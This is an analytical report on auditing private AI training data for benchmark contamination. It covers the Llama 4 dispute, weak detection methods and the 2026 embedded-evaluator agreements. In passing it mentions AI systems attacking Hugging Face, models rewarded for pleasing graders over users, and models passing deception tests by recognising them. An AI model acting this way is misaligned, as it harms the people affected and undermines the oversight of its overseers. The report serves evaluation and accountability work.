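# Independent audits of private AI training data for benchmark contamination

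## What contamination is and why outsiders cannot check for it

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants of them in an AI model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score their models and compare them with rivals. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's word that a score is free of contamination. One proposed remedy, which does not exist yet, is a system of independent audits in which an outside body would search the private data under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion.

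### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of language models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. The next day an anonymous post accused the company of cheating. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer claimed that Meta's internal model kept falling short of the best open models, and that company leadership had suggested mixing the test sets of various benchmarks into post-training, the stages that follow the first and largest stage of training. The writer called this unacceptable and said they had resigned and asked Meta to leave their name out of the technical report.

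Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied on X that the claims were "simply not true", as ITPro reported in *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. He blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on bugs from a fast rollout.

Later reports about Llama 4 concern which versions of the model Meta tested. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's complaint that Meta had built its marketing on a version it never released, which did well on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In a Financial Times interview in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had improved its scores by not using the same model for every benchmark. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*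 rightly presents this as confirmation of benchmark manipulation, but a team can pick the best variant for each test without training on the test. LeCun's remark might reasonably make a reader more suspicious of Al-Dahle's denial, but it is not evidence about what the training data contained.

Twenty months after the release, the accusation still rests on an anonymous post and the defence on an executive's statement. The downloadable weights did not help much because the question was about the training data, which Meta had not published. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar dispute over OpenAI's o3 model and the reasoning test ARC-AGI, in which critics alleged cheating, OpenAI denied it, and outsiders had no good way to check.

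### How test questions get into the training data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape how it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The training corpus is the data from all of these stages. It can be hard to establish what the corpus includes because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, public reports often omit some stages, and a developer's internal records may too.

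*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, defines contamination as benchmark examples or close variants in *pretraining* data. That definition would exclude the Llama 4 allegation, since the anonymous writer described test sets going into post-training. A wider definition that covers the whole training corpus, including post-training data, better fits the actual disputes.

A score on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, is useful because it indicates how a model would do on other problems of the same sort. It stops doing so once the model can recall the answers from its training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI reported as doing very well on programming puzzles from the site Codeforces, with no contamination. An outside check later found that the model solved ten out of ten puzzles from before 2021 and none of the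 more recent ones it tried. Ten is a small sample, but memorisation would produce this pattern.

Much contamination is probably accidental. Benchmark authors post their questions on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers collect them. Some benchmarks reuse text that was already public (the reading test SQuAD draws on Wikipedia), so a model can be trained on the underlying passages even if no one copied the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model can also lead to contamination, because the evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer may store them and train a later model on them.

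Developers also use data that no crawler collected. They license text from publishers, pay people to write examples and generate synthetic data with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, describes a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Any of these sources could contain test material. For instance, a contractor might borrow from a benchmark, or a model that has memorised one might reproduce it in slightly different words.

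Finally, developers sometimes include benchmark material on purpose, which can be proper. Many benchmarks have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) included GSM8K's training split in the later training of its open model OLMo 2, left the test split out, and disclosed this. Including the test split too would have been the kind of thing the anonymous writer accused Meta of. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer used only the training split or both.

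### What developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues looked at results published before September 2024 for the flagship models of 30 developers, and asked whether the public could learn anything meaningful about "train-test overlap", their more neutral name for test data in the training set. A developer passed if it had opened its training data, or if it had published overlap figures for the tests it reported and clearly explained its method. Nine passed. Four (AI2, EleutherAI, Together AI and the BigCode project) had opened their data, and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published their own analyses. The other 21 reported scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap.

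Nine out of 30 is low, and even that makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers checked only whether a developer had described a method, not whether the method was any good. Outsiders can verify the answer only for the four with open data. For the other five, they have a figure from the company whose score is at stake, which is better than nothing. GPT-4, the model in the Codeforces example, is one of those five.

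Disclosure has not obviously improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team made others stricter. One of the new indicators is whether the developer measures and discloses train-test overlap, and the researchers found that no company does so adequately, including IBM, which scored 95 overall.

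It also includes Meta, which the team assessed on Llama 4. Zhang and colleagues had given Meta credit for the overlap analysis it published with Llama 3.1. The two projects use different standards, so the comparison does not prove that Meta stopped measuring overlap. Still, Meta had not published adequate information for Llama 4, the only Llama model for which there was a public dispute over whether it had been trained on test sets.

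The same index also covers whether any third party that is financially independent of the developer has direct access to the training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which helps run the index, lists this as "Not disclosed" for o3 in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, along with the size of the data and the languages in it. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

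Anthropic's system card from September 2026 reports results on ArXivMath, whose maintainers draw research-level maths problems from new papers each month, partly so that models will not have seen them. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic writes that the source abstracts may have ended up in that data, that it has not verified this, and that "some contamination cannot be ruled out".

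The next model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86.73%. The gap is a little over two problems out of 49, so a handful of leaked abstracts could in principle account for all of it, though there may have been no leak. Anthropic could presumably find out by searching its corpus, but nobody else can. The case also shows that fresh questions are a weak general solution, because they stay fresh only until a developer trains on newer data.

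Anthropic does try to remove test material in other cases. *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the company's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes filtering across the whole corpus but says some leakage is inevitable. That seems a fair expectation for any developer at this scale. The useful question is then how much got through, and on which tests, and again only the developer can look that up.

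### Why testing the model does not settle it

Researchers have devised many tests that may detect contamination from the model itself, without access to its training data. One gives the model the start of a test question and checks whether it completes the rest word for word. Others measure the probability the model assigns to the words of a question, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one, which would suggest that the file was in its training data.

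This sometimes works well enough to embarrass a developer, but it is unreliable as a general check. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki et al., 2026) tested three leading statistical methods on 25 models, and only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

Their experiment tested three detection methods on OLMo 2, whose training data AI2 publishes, so the researchers knew the right answers. OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training split, but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or DROP. Each method judged all six splits at three model sizes, and should have flagged only GSM8K's training split each time. Out of 18 verdicts each, the methods got 12, 13 and 9 right, while answering "not trained on" every time would have got 15 right.

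Each method failed in its own way:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the model's response to the suspect text with its response to similar text that it has definitely not seen. It correctly flagged GSM8K's training split, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP at every model size. The researchers suspect that the two splits of a benchmark differ slightly in difficulty or style, and that the method mistook this difference for a sign of training.
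- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** avoids the need for unseen text by generating an artificial comparison set. It caught the GSM8K training at only one of the three model sizes, and it could not run on GSM8K's test split at all, because the split was too small. Size seems to be the main trouble. On a separate set of models, giving the generator far more text to learn from raised the number of correct verdicts from 12 out of 32 to 23.
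- **CoDeC** gives each dataset a contamination score. Its scores could distinguish broad sources, such as pretraining text from benchmarks the model had never trained on, but they came out much the same for the training and test splits of a single benchmark.

The researchers ran the methods on default settings and on models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest models. They also see some use for CoDeC in comparing many models on one dataset and identifying outliers. But the failures match what others have found. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) interprets the wider literature as describing two separate faults: a comparison set that does not match the suspect text, and a sample too small to show anything. An outsider will often face both, because benchmarks are small and matching text is scarce.

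Zarzecki and colleagues also ran two of the methods on company models whose training data is private. The methods flagged most of the model families as suspicious on at least some benchmarks, including Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, while Google's Gemma 3 looked cleaner. But LLM Dataset Inference had wrongly flagged two benchmarks in every size of OLMo 2, so a flag on Llama 3.2 is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot check it against the model's training data.

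All this assumes that the developer is not trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could fine-tune a model to avoid revealing its training data. Rewording the test questions before training on them would also make contamination harder to detect, since, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, detectors that do well on verbatim copies do worse on paraphrases. A clean result is therefore least informative when people suspect cheating. Searching the training data is also difficult, partly because of paraphrases, but fine-tuning the model can't hide the data from someone who has it.

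### What an audit would add

In an audit, an outside body checks a claim against evidence the public cannot see and publishes a conclusion others can rely on. Database benchmarks already have something similar. *The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023), a specification for testing database systems, provides for a third party to verify that a vendor followed detailed rules when producing its score. This is meant to make scores more credible and easier to reproduce.

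Several other arrangements can look like an audit. If Meta had released Llama 4's post-training data, that would have been public disclosure, and anyone could have searched the data, as they can with OLMo, without having to trust an auditor. Inviting an outside laboratory to run Llama 4 on new questions would have been an evaluation of the model. It would have shown how good Llama 4 was, but outsiders would still have had to infer whether the training data was contaminated, using the kind of inference that worked so badly above.

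Meta's denial was closest to an attestation, which is a developer's formal statement that something is true, without the underlying evidence, although Meta made it informally in a post on X. The overlap figures that five developers had published by 2024 are more detailed than Al-Dahle's denial, and a false figure would probably be more embarrassing if discovered. But they belong in the same category because nobody outside the company can recompute them.

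To audit Llama 4, someone with no stake in the result would have had to search Meta's training data for the test sets on which Meta reported scores, then publish what they found and how thoroughly they had searched. The LDBC specification states that auditing "is not meaningful unless the rules are adequately precise", and Meta's denial of having "trained on test sets" is not precise. An auditor would first have needed to know which test sets Meta meant and whether training on reworded test questions counted.

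## What outside auditors have been allowed to see so far

Outside evaluators now see much more inside leading AI companies than they did a few years ago, and the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026 mention training data. In the assessments described below, evaluators wanted to know how dangerous a model might be or whether it might work against its developer, and none of them searched for test questions. EleutherAI and OpenMined have tried part of the method in a small pilot on a private dataset, but anyone who wanted to audit a leading developer's corpus for contamination would have to adapt an arrangement made for another purpose.

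### Answers without the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. As part of that work, it asked OpenAI about the model's training. OpenAI answered with attestations, which METR could take into account but could not check.

An attestation to an evaluator is probably stronger evidence than a denial on X. The evaluator chooses the question, so the company has less room to answer a vaguer one, and a former employee can more easily contradict a specific answer later. But an attestation can't reveal mistakes the company doesn't know it has made. If a contractor had copied benchmark questions into a fine-tuning set, OpenAI's staff could mistakenly say, in good faith, that they had never trained on the benchmark.

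According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI also tells website owners that they can keep its crawler, GPTBot, off their pages with a robots.txt file (a standard set of instructions for crawlers) or by blocking the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for it. A benchmark's authors could block GPTBot and check their server logs for visits, but they still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had obtained their questions from a copy on another site or in a dataset it had licensed.

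### Access to models and company information

The next step up is access to the model before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested o3. They received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during its development) and the final candidates for launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the practice to GPT-4 and describes outside teams using their own methods to examine whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive people, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

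Early checkpoints could be somewhat useful to a contamination auditor. If a model's score on a public test jumped between two checkpoints while its score on fresh questions of the same difficulty barely moved, the training in between would look suspicious. However, this is an inference from the model's behavior, with the weaknesses that Zarzecki and colleagues found in such methods. The evaluators had also asked for the checkpoints to study other risks, not contamination.

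METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

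Unlike in a pre-release test, METR assessed the company as a whole in this exercise, and it intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not there is a new model to release. A contamination audit might benefit from the same schedule, since developers keep adding data and retraining. The disclosure rule would suit such an audit less well, because a company that can decide which non-public facts appear could, in principle, withhold the finding that its training data contains benchmark material.

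On November 5, 2026, METR published a later assessment, of Anthropic alone, on how much the company's use of AI is speeding up its own research and development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern the assessment caused about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. This outside inquiry told the public something important about a private company. But METR could study the pace of Anthropic's research by looking at how its engineers work and how quickly its models improve, so it had no obvious need to read the training corpus, let alone search it for benchmark questions.

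### The September pledges

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much more access, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI models and datasets. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access."

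In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a developer's premises and systems for a set period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why some evaluators want this. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who control them, argues that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and an evaluator can't learn about those by questioning the model.

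Apollo doesn't discuss contamination, but its argument applies fairly well, because the finished model gives only unreliable signs of what was in the training data. Employee-like access could solve most of the problem if it meant the access given to employees who work on training data. Someone at the company must be able to search the corpus to filter out test material, and an evaluator with the same permissions could run the same search.

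The pledges did not settle whose access the evaluators would get, or to what. Several groups tried to fill in the details within weeks. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want every frontier company to host evaluators, on conditions that include these:

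- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organization or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.
- The evaluators should have full editorial control.
- A company should host several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had.

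The letter covers companies' training practices as well as their models, which could include how a company removes test questions from its data. But the letter is about AI risk, and a company could meet all of these conditions without anyone looking at a benchmark.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, followed on September 21. It recommends starting with at least three areas: how companies monitor AI agents working internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue the goals their developers intend. The researchers want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They describe their recommendations as a starting point, so the list isn't meant to exclude other subjects, but a developer that follows it would leave benchmark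 contamination until later.

The next day, OpenAI published its own preferences, naming four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix what they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also agreed to let outsiders assess models during training, instead of only before launch, but at that point it had not named a partner or set terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

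Delaying publication for repairs makes sense when an evaluator has found a security hole, because publishing it could help an attacker. The case for delay is weaker for contamination, because nobody can exploit a contaminated score, and while the finding stays private, customers will keep comparing models by a number the developer knows is doubtful. A short delay to let the developer check for errors would be reasonable, but it shouldn't last until the next model replaces this one.

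### What the November agreements cover

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That access would be a decent basis for a contamination audit if it covered the whole training corpus. But OpenAI says the first assessments are about alignment and safeguards, and the terms for each organization are narrower.

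| Assessor | Subject | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, "relevant training data", evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and evaluation rollouts, and monitoring records from that run |
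| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and the terms for Apollo mention "relevant training data." They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These closely match the claims in Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make before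 it can safely continue.

Relevance presumably depends on these claims. To assess the first one, Apollo might look for training tasks in which a model earned a higher score by deceiving the system that graded it. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor what a grader would reward over what users had asked for. A web page in the pretraining data that reproduced a maths benchmark would give Apollo no evidence about such behavior, so OpenAI could withhold the page and still keep to its terms.

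METR's agreement with OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample rollouts from that run, which are records of a model's individual attempts at tasks. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would test the monitors meant to catch bad behavior.

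If OpenAI had used questions from a public benchmark as training tasks in that run, they would be in the rollouts, but METR could easily miss them. If 500 rollouts out of a million were attempts at benchmark questions, someone who read 1,000 rollouts chosen at random would have only about a 39% chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognize it. Searching for the benchmark's wording would work much better, but METR's task is to find misaligned behavior, and a model that answers a leaked maths question correctly is not misbehaving. METR would also learn nothing about test questions in the pretraining data, because the material comes from one reinforcement learning run.

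Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment, six weeks on site starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as broader than outside evaluators have generally had, but "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the task was meant to require).

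Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful for OpenAI, but it is further from an audit than the other three.

### Redaction, staff statements and publication

An auditor could have excellent access and still be unable to tell the public much, so the publication rules in the Apollo and Transluce agreements matter. Some of these rules are better than one might expect.

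Apollo will publish two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI receives that report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redaction.

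An auditor could probably still report contamination with redactions of this sort. It could say that it found 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions in the corpus without quoting the documents that contained them. It might have more trouble explaining how it searched, because developers also keep the size and sources of the corpus secret.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction for a safety assessment, since Apollo and others think some of the worst risks come from those models. It would matter much less for a contamination audit, because customers rely mostly on scores for released models.

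The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to NPR, OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can ask for permission to talk to more people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

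OpenAI has a legitimate interest in this rule, because an engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story, and it would be unfair to publish an offhand remark as a finding about the company. But the rule brings back the problem with the GPT-5 answers. Suppose an engineer told an auditor in passing that a vendor's dataset had been full of benchmark questions. If OpenAI would not attest to this, the auditor could publish it only after confirming it independently. That might take an afternoon with the full corpus, but it might be impossible with only the data OpenAI considered relevant.

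Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing power but pays nothing to Transluce or its staff. Transluce can request more access during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That publication rule puts little burden on the developer and would be valuable in any audit of training data, because readers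 could see if an auditor had asked for the fine-tuning data and been turned down.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

People who had worked on safety at OpenAI were already doubtful before it announced the agreements. The company fired three of them in the autumn. Roose and Newton (2026) reported in October, in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, that two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

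Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, was more positive. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and deserved some credit for a voluntary program. He also thought it plausible that the program met OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, but he agreed that it fell short of what Altman had pledged on September 12.

In early December, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that, even before this complaint, Apollo had described the agreed terms as falling short of what it thinks a credible assessment needs, so it had begun with low expectations and was now saying that OpenAI had not met even those.

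Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the talks. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims in question. As of December 5, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

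Apollo seems to have the stronger case under the published terms. OpenAI promised access to "models" and "checkpoints" in the plural, and two of the four claims are about safety tests and internal use, which nobody could assess from one part of one model's training. But the terms cover only a first stage and only "selected" models, and Chen specifically referred to *initial* access. OpenAI may have meant to start small and expand access later. The public reports of his reply do not include what he considers the correct description, so it is hard to judge how much the two sides disagree.

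A scope like the one Meinke describes would be close to useless for a contamination audit. Apollo might learn something about subversion from a single stage of training, because that stage either rewarded subversion or didn't. But an auditor who found no test questions in one part of the corpus could not rule out that they were in another, such as the post-training data at issue in the Llama 4 dispute.

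### What would have to change

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer and report the results publicly. This format would suit contamination well. The most obvious change is that a developer could add the claim that its corpus did not contain the questions from a particular benchmark, and the assessor would treat it like the other four. Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point, and they draw on independent auditing in other industries, so the approach itself is not limited to scheming.

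Current agreements offer assessors relevant data, selected transcripts or samples from one run. To check for contamination, an assessor would need to search all of the data behind a released model, from pretraining onward, and have a way to confirm that the developer had not left anything out. The data could stay on the developer's premises. OpenAI's protocols already provide for a secure on-site environment, which is one of the more expensive things an audit would need.

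It may be easier to start by checking whether OpenAI's models trained on the company's internal alignment evaluations, which Transluce is reviewing. A model that had seen a test for deception during training might pass by recognizing the test, which would make the result nearly worthless as evidence of alignment. OpenAI would want to know this for its own reasons, and Transluce would already have the test material.

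Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but have not finalized the details. It could include a search of the training data for those evaluations. Customers still couldn't tell from that search whether to believe OpenAI's scores on public benchmarks. But once an outsider had searched a leading developer's training data for test questions, other developers would find it a little harder to say that this can't be done.

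## Deciding which claim to audit and what data the auditor must see

The claim "We decontaminated our training data" is hard to audit because a developer could truthfully make it after running a weak filter over part of its data. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on a more precise claim before any search begins. That claim determines which data the auditor needs.

### Turning a weak claim into an auditable one

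Suppose a developer reports a score on MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition maths problems in its test set, and says it decontaminated its training data. The decontamination claim describes a procedure but not its result. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran a filter even if the filter left half the test problems in the training data.

A better example comes from *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026), which traces the public records behind four model releases. In the card for its Nemotron-Cascade dataset, NVIDIA states that it dropped every software-engineering example whose source repository also appears in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs. Anyone with the data could check whether NVIDIA did this. The MATH claim needs six additions to meet the same standard.

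The claim should specify the model version, because a company may have dozens of saved versions that were not all trained on the same data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for later-stage training, began reinforcement learning from a checkpoint saved before the end of its fine-tuning run, so the model saw some examples fewer times than the training plan implied. It also started from an existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. A developer who builds on an existing model may know nothing about its pretraining data and should say openly that the claim excludes it. In the MATH example, the developer should identify the exact weights with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and name any earlier model it built on.

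An auditor has to know which version and split of a benchmark to search for. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, but one of the scores in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses only the 2,158 without images. AI2 filtered part of the data for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025) against every split of the benchmarks in its evaluation suite, because it sometimes tests on training splits. Our hypothetical developer reports only a score on MATH's test split, so it can limit its claim to the 5,000 problems in that split and their solutions, and keep training on the 7,500 problems in the training split.

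The claim should cover the whole training corpus. If it covers only some training stages, the developer should list them. Otherwise, the audit may end in a dispute over scope like the current one between Apollo and OpenAI.

Defining a match is the hardest part, and developers do it very differently. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a medical model, flags any training sample that shares eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a benchmark question, then removes it if a closer comparison finds the two texts similar enough. NVIDIA uses a language model to sort suspicious pairs into direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers, leaked methods and harmless resemblances, and removes a sample only if the model rates the contamination as severe. Two developers using these different rules could search identical data and honestly report different amounts of contamination.

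It seems safer to count paraphrased test questions as contamination, because previous work has found that training on paraphrased or translated questions can raise scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on copies of the MATH test set. The models' advantage disappeared when the problems were reworded, so they seem to have memorised the wording and learned little else. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and the previous work used larger ones.

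Training data may also leak test problems without repeating their wording. To make one of its maths datasets, AI2 took each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's training split and generated 100 similar ones. In a trial run, this data raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. This was fair because AI2 used the training split. If a developer did the same with the test split, a text search could miss all the new problems because their numbers and wording might differ, but most readers would still call it contamination. The definition should therefore include anything generated from a test problem, which an auditor can check by looking at how the developer made the data.

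The claim should give the corpus's cut-off date, the last date on which data entered it. For an old benchmark like MATH, the date mainly keeps people from applying the claim to later versions of the model. For a benchmark that keeps adding questions, such as ArXivMath, it determines which questions could have leaked.

**The tolerated amount.** Claiming zero contamination would be risky for any developer with trillions of words of web text, because one stray forum post would make the claim false. A claim that tolerates some contamination needs a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models did about as well with up to 10 copies of the MATH test set in their pretraining data as with none, and that scores jumped to the maximum at around 100. Ten copies could still raise the scores of today's leading models, which are vastly larger than any in these experiments, because larger models gained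 more from any given number of copies.

It is easier to defend a limit on the number of test problems that leaked, counting each problem once. If 50 of the 5,000 problems leaked, recalling their answers could add at most one percentage point to the score. A reader comparing two models eight points apart could accept that. On a set as small as ArXivMath's, one leaked problem is worth about two points, so the limit would have to be zero.

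A limit on the share of training data that is contaminated would be much less informative than a limit on the share of benchmark questions that match the training data. NVIDIA removed only about 0.09% of its post-training samples for contamination, but those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of all the questions it checked.

With all six additions, the developer's claim might read:

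> At most 50 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set (file fingerprint A) appear in the data on which we trained Model X 2.1 (weights fingerprint B). The claim covers pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including synthetic, vendor and user data, up to 30 June 2026. A problem appears if a training item contains its question or solution verbatim, reworded or translated, or if anyone generated the item from the problem.

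This is an uglier sentence than the original, but an auditor could find it false.

Even this claim does not cover everything that can inflate a score. AI2 chose data for Olmo 3 partly by running small trials and keeping the datasets that raised results on benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K. This is a common and sensible way to build a model, and it doesn't require any test question to enter the corpus. It may still make a model score somewhat better on those benchmarks than on similar problems elsewhere. Adhikesaven and colleagues would class this as an indirect dependency, one that shapes development without entering the training data. A contamination audit would not measure it, so a clean result is not evidence that it did not happen.

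### What the auditor would need at each stage

OLMo 2 shows roughly how varied training data can be, even at a modest scale. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its pretraining data included web pages, code, academic papers, maths websites, proofs and Wikipedia. Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix. For this stage, AI2 reused some of the pretraining sources and added instruction data, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and curated maths. Post-training used three kinds of data. A commercial developer would probably have all of this, plus data from vendors and users.

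| Material | What to ask for | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The filtered text the model trained on, how often each source was repeated, and the raw text or a large sample of it | Test questions that came in from the web, and how many the filter missed |
| Mid-training mixes | The final mix and the sources of each part | Benchmark-like maths, code and question sets |
| Fine-tuning examples | Prompts, answers and pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Test questions with worked solutions |
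| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, answer keys, test environments, grading code and any models that act as judges | Test questions that became training tasks |
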